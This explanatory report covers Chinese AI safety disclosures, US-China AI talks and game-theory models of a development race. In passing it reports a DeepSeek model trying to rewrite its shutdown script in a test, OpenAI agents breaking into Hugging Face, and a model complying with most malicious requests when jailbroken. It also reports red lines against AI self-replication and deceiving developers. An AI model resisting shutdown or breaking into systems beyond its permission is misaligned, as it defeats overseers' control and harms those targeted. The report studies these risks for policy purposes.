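Chinese people pay attention to practical warnings about AI. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity response team warned about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent nicknamed "the lobster". Attackers could hide instructions in a web page and make the agent leak its user's data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", and the topic passed a million views on the social network RedNote, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Page views measure curiosity more than fear. The warning and the manual show that Chinese officials are willing to discuss familiar AI risks, such as data theft, with the public.

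### What companies publish about safety

Anthropic reported that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluations, but Anthropic is an interested party. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, the company released the paper with this count during Trump's visit to China in May 2026, while Congress was debating the chip controls it wanted.

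A separate count by the research firm SemiAnalysis supports the general picture. It covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the companies published model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of release. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

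Anthropic counted companies, while SemiAnalysis counted models. One evaluation was enough for a company to pass in Anthropic's count, but a company that tested its best model thoroughly and then released ten small variants would score badly in SemiAnalysis's. Comparing the countries fairly would require the same count for American companies. Neither count includes tests that companies kept private, and Lee cites a report that DeepSeek evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results.

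Chinese companies have published more since SemiAnalysis finished counting. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside testers' evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Some companies also limited what they released. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

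Chinese companies had made safety promises before. In 2024 Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, international pledges made in Seoul. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, have also written a risk framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should never cross.

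DeepSeek drew on that framework for a policy it published on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each area, DeepSeek will place a new model in one of three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
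|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of red lines, measures to reduce the risk and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | The committee's approval, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and a written record |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own online service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. The company therefore decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, according to Liu (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. In a late-November test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% of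 trials with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

A model's tier depends on what other companies do. If a competitor published a very dangerous model, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would fall into L1 and escape the committee's review. The same model could land in L2 or L3 if competitors held back. DeepSeek's restraint therefore depends partly on other companies' restraint, as Anthropic's proposed pause does. DeepSeek's own managers and staff sit on the committee, and Liu doubts that companies will always keep their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

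More disclosure does not mean the models are becoming safer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in May that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its measures of frontier risk had risen severalfold.

Documents for investors allow another, imperfect comparison. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks" when it listed its shares. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* presents AI that pursues long-term goals "without human supervision" as the last step in the company's plan for new products. It also advertises a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, which put Z.ai's model ahead of Claude Fable 5. Z.ai's prospectus would be a fairer comparison, because a company has more reason to discuss disasters when it first sells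 shares than when it reports half-year results.

### Why American companies warn

Critics often explain the warnings as marketing. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" before he gave similar warnings. If the critics are right, we would expect companies to warn most loudly when they need customers or investors, and to avoid expensive precautions.

The timing of Anthropic's June report is consistent with this argument. The company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion about a week before filing to go public on 1 June, and it published the report three days after filing. The Fudan researchers add that evidence of danger is also evidence of ability, because investors can read the same figures as proof that Claude is ahead. They also note that Amodei did not sign the best-known earlier call for a pause, in 2023.

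The second prediction fits the evidence poorly. Early in 2026 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government told its agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, which Anthropic said would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. The dispute may have improved the company's reputation, as the Fudan researchers suggest, but few companies would give up that much revenue for publicity. The dispute is weaker evidence about loss of control, since both bans concern what people do with AI.

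Delays in training are more relevant. Liu reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Two months is a substantial delay when the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best public American one. But outsiders can't easily confirm the original schedule, and Anthropic could make up the lost time if the delay sped up later work.

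Employees' warnings are the hardest to explain as marketing. Coxon gave up his job, and many of the people who signed the July petition probably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. But employees can be mistaken about the danger, and those who join Anthropic are more likely than most people to have worried about it already.

Another explanation is that the companies want rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to suppress cheaper open models. The economist Stephen Moore argued similarly in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's greed is handing the AI race to China* (2026) that the standards body that Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed would be another barrier for small competitors. Roytburg agrees that extensive testing and verification would be easiest for a few rich companies,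 but she doesn't claim that excluding rivals is their motive.

A company that warns of danger in order to obtain burdensome rules should support costly requirements for the whole industry. OpenAI has done the opposite in some states. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, says it tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. This makes OpenAI look inconsistent, but it is evidence against that motive for its warnings. The motive fits Anthropic better, because a pause that binds everyone would keep the competitors in their current order, and Anthropic is at or near the top.

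None of these motives rules out sincere belief. Amodei could think that AI might kill everyone and also notice that the rules he favours would help his company. The practical test of sincerity is whether a company accepts restrictions that would hurt it more than they hurt its rivals. Anthropic met that test when it refused the Defense Department's terms, but its proposal for a pause doesn't meet it, because everyone would have to stop together.

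### Why Chinese companies say less

State control of speech explains part of the difference. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party's goals for AI seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. If fear of officials keeps companies quiet, they should speak up more once officials raise a subject. Events fit that prediction only loosely. The government's framework had included loss of control since 2024, yet SemiAnalysis found very few published safety results in September 2026. Several companies did announce new precautions in the weeks after the framework's third version came out, but they were also reacting to the Hugging Face breach and to more capable models of their own, so the timing doesn't show how much the framework contributed.

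Political control also affects which risks the companies work on. Lee writes that a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from a model that produces politically sensitive text than from one that crosses a future capability threshold. Producing such text can end the developer's business now. After the foreign ministry's response to Amodei, a Chinese executive who endorsed his slowdown would also contradict the government.

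A shortage of money and compute explains less of the silence. Hajdari reports that many Chinese developers lack the compute for extensive safety training and have focused on making their models more capable. This may help explain why DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests in a US government test that used common tricks to get around its safeguards. But if shortages explained the silence, the richest companies should have published the most all along, and SemiAnalysis's count was very low even though it included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Publishing the results of a test the company has already run also costs almost nothing.

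If Chinese companies were quiet about AI's dangers because they cared mainly about applications, those that want AGI should be the most outspoken. Z.ai fits this prediction, as it signed the Seoul commitments and its founder has called for international cooperation on self-improving AI. DeepSeek doesn't, since it published its policy on severe risks only in December 2026, although its founder told investors that the company would pursue AGI.

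Chinese experts may also sincerely think that the danger is further away. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a long safety report that AGI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, which summarizes the report, the think tank also found most coding models poorly protected against misuse for cyberattacks, so it was evidently willing to publish bad news about present risks. LeCun, whom Chinese officials cannot silence, also doubts that the danger is near.

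If this explanation is right, Chinese views should change as models improve, and there are signs that they are. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a government research academy has invited companies to register for a new round of safety assessments. Thorbecke describes a Shanghai laboratory that tested five leading open-weight models and found early forms of the abilities a system would need to escape control.

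Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to play down the warnings. They are behind, and a general pause would keep them there. They also earn money by attracting users to open models, which strict rules on releasing models would restrict. Chinese officials who call the American warnings a bid for dominance are therefore defending their own companies' interests, which is what they accuse Amodei of doing for Anthropic. A proposal that left lagging companies some room to catch up would better test whether these officials object to the slowdown itself or only to staying behind.

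## What have US-China talks on AI produced so far?

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting devoted to AI in May 2024, about five years after experts outside government started talking. The officials' most specific result is one sentence about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, but they have published almost nothing about how either would work. None of these agreements limits what a company may train, release or sell.

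### Experts met first

Diplomats call talks between governments "Track 1" and talks between experts outside government "Track 2". In Track 2 talks, experts can try out a compromise without committing anyone to it, and officials can disown the result if it proves unpopular at home.

In 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, began unofficial "Track 2" talks on military AI with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks were held in neutral countries, funded by two private foundations, and continued through the pandemic and a change of American president. By their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the two teams had agreed on several principles, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*: AI weapons should obey the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish fighters from civilians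 and to avoid disproportionate harm; people should keep "appropriate" oversight or control of these weapons; and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The organisers wrote that account, so they had some reason to stress success. The principles also leave room for disagreement, since each army can decide how much oversight is appropriate. The teams knew they might be using the same words for different things, so they started a glossary. They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, rather than negotiating shared ones, and began with six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction".

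The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023, brought together scientists who worried about losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among the leading participants. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI systems. No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, or unduly increase its own power. No system should help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it can do any of these things. At a later meeting in Venice, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on ways to verify that each party keeps an agreement.

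The red line on self-improvement comes closest to the companies' commercial plans. Anthropic and Z.ai both intend to have AI increasingly do the work of building its successors. Neither plan clearly crosses the line while engineers still approve the work, but the scientists did not specify how closely engineers would have to review it, and they had no power over any company.

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had held their own talks with Chinese experts, meeting twice in Geneva during 2023. The Chinese participants came from universities and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which compete with the American companies, did not take part.

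### From Bletchley to Geneva

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed its declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or by accident, and promised to keep cooperating, but they set no rules for companies.

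In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American account, Watson's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), lists who attended. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies, led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the ministries for science and industry, the main economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

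The American officials wanted to explain how they managed AI risks and to keep a line of communication open. They also complained about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main place for governing AI. Before the meeting, American officials had said that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. Each side raised a complaint the other was unlikely to act on. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second meeting.

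The two governments agreed more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China and many other countries co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI, which the United States co-sponsored. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and both of these left out military uses, so each government could support the other's resolution without giving anything up.

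On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry said it had suspended talks with the United States on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The two sides had held only one round of those talks, in November 2023. China did not suspend the AI talks, and the two sides discussed a second round of AI talks when Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August, but it did not take place while Biden was president. The suspension showed that a dispute over Taiwan could easily halt talks on a different subject. It also closed the channel in which officials would most naturally have discussed AI and nuclear weapons.

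### One sentence about nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement on human control of nuclear weapons was the first time the two presidents had jointly set a limit on what AI may do. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) calls it an important public consensus. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same understanding months earlier, so their talks may have helped officials find acceptable wording. The US government had already committed to human control in its 2022 nuclear strategy, so for Washington the statement mainly added China's agreement to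 an existing policy.

The statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons required very little of either country, because no military leader is known to want AI to make that decision. It covers only the decision itself, so an AI system could still interpret radar data or recommend targets, and a president with ten minutes to decide might follow its advice. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, so each has to trust the other to comply.

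The statement also has little to do with commercial competition. Companies don't earn money by automating the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, so the statement cost OpenAI and DeepSeek no revenue.

### The gap in 2025

The two governments had planned a second round of official talks, according to researchers at Fudan University, but it did not take place after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, China signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined to. The United States and China then spent much of the spring raising tariffs on each other's goods.

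Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce in the trade war. They named AI as an area with good prospects for cooperation but set no date for their officials to meet. The AI talks had lapsed without either government announcing their end.

### The trade negotiators take over

AI returned to the US-China agenda before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to press reports cited by Fudan University, the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the US, and their trade negotiators were coordinating it. The proposed agenda had narrowed to three risks: frontier models that fail unexpectedly or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models.

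Part of the new interest came from Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that Chinese officials first suspected hype or an excuse to restrict access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure remained exposed. This gave Beijing a security reason to want rules on misuse and crisis communication, regardless of what its companies stood to earn.

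The summit produced more on trade than on AI. The two governments created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage disputes before they turned into new tariffs or bans. The trade board would reportedly discuss cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods on each side. On AI, officials discussed a safety protocol, but Lee described it only as something to watch before the leaders met again in September.

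Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend before that September summit. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two sides had agreed on a hotline and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) and reported them as part of the trade consultations.

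China's Ministry of Commerce called the Bessent-He talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI, leaving out Geneva, where the ministry had no delegate. This suggests that the Chinese government, too, saw the talks as a new start.

The change of negotiators had some advantages. Bessent and He are much more senior than the officials who went to Geneva, and they already had reasons to meet often. The New York meeting was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, while the Geneva group met once. Trade negotiators also control things the other country wants, so Bessent and He could in principle trade a concession on safety for one on tariffs or market access. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation could only complain about restrictions.

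That possibility is also a danger, because a government that treats safety as something to trade for concessions has a reason to withhold cooperation until the other offers enough in return. The AI talks could also collapse along with the trade truce, although keeping the Geneva talks separate from trade did not save them. Trade officials are unlikely to know what counts as losing control of a model. Technology officials attended the Geneva talks, but the two governments have not said which technical agencies will support the new dialogue.

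Researchers at Fudan University expected the change to shift the talks towards export controls and the rules for AI models. The published outcomes don't confirm this. They cover AI and tariffs in separate items without linking them, and any bargaining that linked them has not been made public.

Bessent is an unlikely person to negotiate a slowdown. He is the official best placed to find out whether China would pause, but he said in September that it would not and that the United States therefore could not.

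### What the two governments wrote down in Washington

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the last evening. Xinhua published the Chinese government's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day, with AI as the seventh item.

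The two passages on AI are three sentences each. They are similar enough that officials probably negotiated them together, but a comparison in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that they differ in a few words.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
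| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't mention this and uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an "SI incident" includes a mishap with an ordinary coding agent. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had started their glossary to prevent this kind of confusion.

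Neither text names any of the three risks that officials had considered in May. "Risks and benefits" could cover those risks, but also job losses or medical research. State media blamed a lack of time. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two sides had left specific questions for November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 says the next meeting should settle how to classify risks, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, what information each must share, and what should happen if one fails to report.

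These questions show that the channel was far from working. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other.

The two governments may want warnings about different things. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, while the Chinese account calls for warnings about models that escape or go out of control. OpenAI's agents did both when they broke into Hugging Face in July, but the target was an American company, and American officials might not have called it a threat to national security. Chinese officials would probably have expected a warning about such an incident, and American officials might have seen no duty to give one.

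Some commentators compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline agreement was much more specific, with an annex that set out the route of the cables and the equipment at each end. A further agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

The new AI channel could also fail in a crisis if the Chinese side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and the Chinese side declined. In a crisis, Chinese leaders may prefer silence to a conversation they have not prepared for. The two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua, but they had not finished it.

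Reporting incidents would not slow companies down, but it could be awkward for them. A useful warning about a model that escaped its test environment would reveal to a foreign government what the model can do, perhaps before its developer has announced the model. Developers would want to keep such reports short and vague, and both governments would have some sympathy because they also want to protect their leading companies' secrets.

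The summit brought no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That is a fair claim for the Board of Trade, which had already started work, but for AI it depends on meetings the two governments had only promised to hold.

### Shenzhen and the missing exchange

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the American plan for the month. He said the next Trump-Xi meeting would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the speech and notes that Trump had been reluctant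 in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The proposed exchange on testing is the closest the official talks have come to addressing how companies develop models. A government that learned from the other's tests might require more testing at home, which could slow development because testing takes time. But exchanging good practice doesn't oblige anyone to adopt it. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plan contained no commitment to slow down.

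The preparations still looked incomplete a week later, on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on AI guardrails, but he did not describe any. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which summarizes other news reports, calls these "minimum guardrails" and reports that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition. On the same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposed worldwide rules.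 He could hold both positions if he wanted a private understanding with Xi but no international law.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls on the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The account doesn't record Trump's agreement, and its passage on his remarks doesn't mention AI. Xinhua does explicitly report other agreements between the two leaders, such as one to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

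Bessent went further the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to every kind of military force. It could affect drones, air defence and the choice of targets, which matter far more in everyday military planning than a nuclear launch.

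But no written statement from the meeting includes Bessent's version. Xi's call for human control covers AI in general, and Bessent may have been describing a conversation that applied the same idea to a military example. Even if the leaders did agree on more, neither army has a text to follow. "Involved" could mean that a soldier approves each strike, or only that an officer switched the system on that morning. The Lima statement was also short, but both governments published it.

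It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue. In the Chinese magazine *Caixin* on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the law professor Abiri still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government has published results that answer the questions left open in September.

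Bessent had said that officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, so they may have met there without announcing it. The governments could also count the presidents' own conversation as the exchange. In that case they kept their promise to talk, but apparently did not use the meeting to define an incident or write the reporting rules. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly mood, with hand-holding and a brief hug. The dispute over chips remained, and the US government had tightened its rules shortly before the meeting.

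### China's alternative: the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two governments also disagree about who else should take part. China has argued since Geneva that AI needs rules agreed among many countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its plan for American dominance in AI. China launched the organization in July 2026.

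Beijing presents it as a way for countries, especially poorer ones that fear being left out, to share the benefits of AI and take part in governing it. The Chinese negotiators had similar wishes for November. 玉渊谭天 wanted more countries to have a voice in the bilateral talks, arguing that everyone would suffer the consequences of a dangerous model.

The Trump administration opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, welcomed the September agreement but warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that the US government had asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. This policy makes the United States very unlikely to join an organization that China leads.

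An organization without the United States could still agree on safety standards or help its members test the models they import. It could not slow frontier development by much, because most new AI compute goes to the United States. It would also have little reason to try, since governments that join to get more access to AI are unlikely to support slowing its development.

The organization may also help Chinese companies commercially. Chinese developers need customers abroad, and officials from poorer countries who meet in Shanghai to discuss AI are a likely audience for cheap, open Chinese models. The American government is also promoting its companies' products to these countries, but only China has built an international organization around such promotion.

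### Who is bound by any of this?

None of the agreements is a treaty, and none includes a way to check whether the other side complies. Bletchley produced a declaration, the General Assembly produced resolutions, and the summits produced each government's own account of what the leaders said. A president who ignored them would suffer only reputational damage. Even that is doubtful for the incident channel, because the two sides never defined an incident, so nobody could accuse a government of failing to report one.

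American critics expected little from the talks. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, regards such talks as mostly procedure, with little substance, according to Fudan University. That describes the record well. The Council on Foreign Relations suspects that China uses dialogue to gain time while it catches up. This is hard to reconcile with the talks so far, in which no one has asked American companies to wait and China has gained no time.

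Sullivan, who oversaw the Geneva talks, argues that high-level consultation should continue because both countries are hurrying to put AI to civilian and military use. A more modest argument for the talks is that officials who have already met can ask each other whether an attack by an AI system was an accident. Neither side has to slow down to get that benefit, which may explain why both governments accepted a channel for talks but rejected anything that would hold back their companies.

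Companies have no role in the official agreements. American developers made their safety commitments of September 2026 in a separate accord with the White House, and the talks with China include no demands on either country's companies.

Abiri wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since a channel for incidents helps only after something has gone wrong. The leaders could discuss this at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, which Xi intends to attend. But the American government, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 to leave AI alone.

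## Does a shared profit motive make restraint easier or harder to agree?

If developers in both countries mainly want money, a slowdown is arguably easier to arrange. Money can be divided into any amount, so a company that would lose more than the others by waiting could be compensated. A rule that binds every developer would also protect their profits, because each could spend less on training and none would have to cut prices in response to a competitor's better model. Z.ai, which spends more than twice its revenue on research and development, could save a great deal in a year when nobody trained a larger model.

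The same motive can also be used to argue that restraint is harder to agree. If every other developer has stopped improving its models, one that secretly continues will soon have the best product and can take customers from the rest. The more the companies want the same customers, the more each could gain by breaking the agreement.

Both incentives are real, and which is stronger depends on how much a party gains by cheating, how soon the others find out, and who suffers if the race ends badly.

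### A worked example

In this example, an American developer and a Chinese developer can each hold back or race. The numbers below are invented and represent profit in arbitrary units.

| | Chinese developer holds back | Chinese developer races |
|---|---|---|
| American developer holds back | 3 each | American 0, Chinese 5 |
| American developer races | American 5, Chinese 0 | 1 each |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing earns 5 instead of 3. If the other races, racing earns 1 instead of 0. So both race and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

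A fine of more than 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice in every case. A government can fine its own companies, but no court has full authority over both an American and a Chinese developer. An agreement between them has to rest mainly on what each can do to the other.

The threat of future racing can do some of the work of a fine, because the two developers meet in the market again and again. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other is racing, and from then on races for good. Let d be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one, and let k be the number of periods before the other side discovers the cheating. A cheat earns 5 in each of those k periods and 1 in every period afterwards. An honest developer earns 3 throughout. Adding up the two streams, with later periods discounted by d, honesty pays as long as

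d^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The agreement can hold only if companies value profits at the time cheating would be discovered at least half as much as profits today. If discovery takes one period, the discount factor d must be at least 0.50, and if it takes four, at least 0.84. Faster detection therefore allows less patient companies to keep an agreement.

Some developers may not be patient enough for restraint. In June, Z.ai had enough cash to cover about a year of losses. A company in that position may care much more about its next release than about its share of a calm market in three years.

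The developers are not equal either. Suppose that holding back freezes the market, so that the leader earns 4 and the follower 2. The follower now has more to gain by cheating, and its condition for holding back becomes d^k ≥ 0.75. If cheating takes four periods to discover, d must be at least 0.93. But the leader could pay the follower 1 in every period, perhaps through licence fees or a share of revenue. Both would then earn 3, and the minimum d would fall back to 0.84. The case for compensation is strongest when the follower wants only money, because it will then accept payment to stay behind.

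An experiment suggests that followers do need special attention. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race tended to choose unsafe development more often. They also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. They had much less at stake than a company's directors do, but the result fits the example. It also suggests that an agreement leaving Chinese developers permanently behind would be fragile.

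### A loss that everyone shares

The example so far leaves out the possible danger of racing, which is the main reason for slowing down. Suppose that whenever either side races, both suffer an expected loss of L. Racing alone now brings 5 − L. If L is at least 2, that is no better than the 3 each side gets from mutual restraint, so neither side gains by breaking an agreement.

Racing also remains stable. If the other side is going to race anyway, a developer suffers the loss L whatever it does. It gets 1 − L by racing and −L by holding back, so it races. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint only if it is confident that the other will also hold back.

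With L at 4, a developer should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will, but this threshold depends on the stakes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. If, in that spirit, we value being left behind at −10 instead of 0, before counting the shared loss, the threshold rises from 33% to 85%. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and still race if each were afraid enough of coming second.

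A company would also bear only part of the loss from a disaster. Its shareholders can lose only what they have invested, while a catastrophe would harm many people who never bought its products. If a company bears a share *a* of the loss, it will keep an agreement only when L is at least 2/*a*. For a company that bears 10%, L must be at least 20, compared with 2 if it bore the whole loss. Two companies that want only profit could therefore both understand the danger and still neglect it.

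*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, and their answers show a similar mismatch. They considered AI users and the public most exposed to AI risks in general, but gave developers, governments and other rule-makers the main responsibility for reducing them. They rated competition among developers and states as one of the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

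A government is accountable for more of the harm than a company is. If it counted half of the loss, it would want to keep an agreement once L reached 4. For any L between 4 and 20, both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but their companies would still want to cheat. Governments may underestimate L, though. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have never experienced it. An executive who takes the loss seriously may therefore be more cautious than an official who doesn't believe in it, even if the executive bears only a tenth of the loss and the official bears half.

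### How careful would the winner be?

Developers can also keep racing and choose how many precautions to take. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built an early and influential model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

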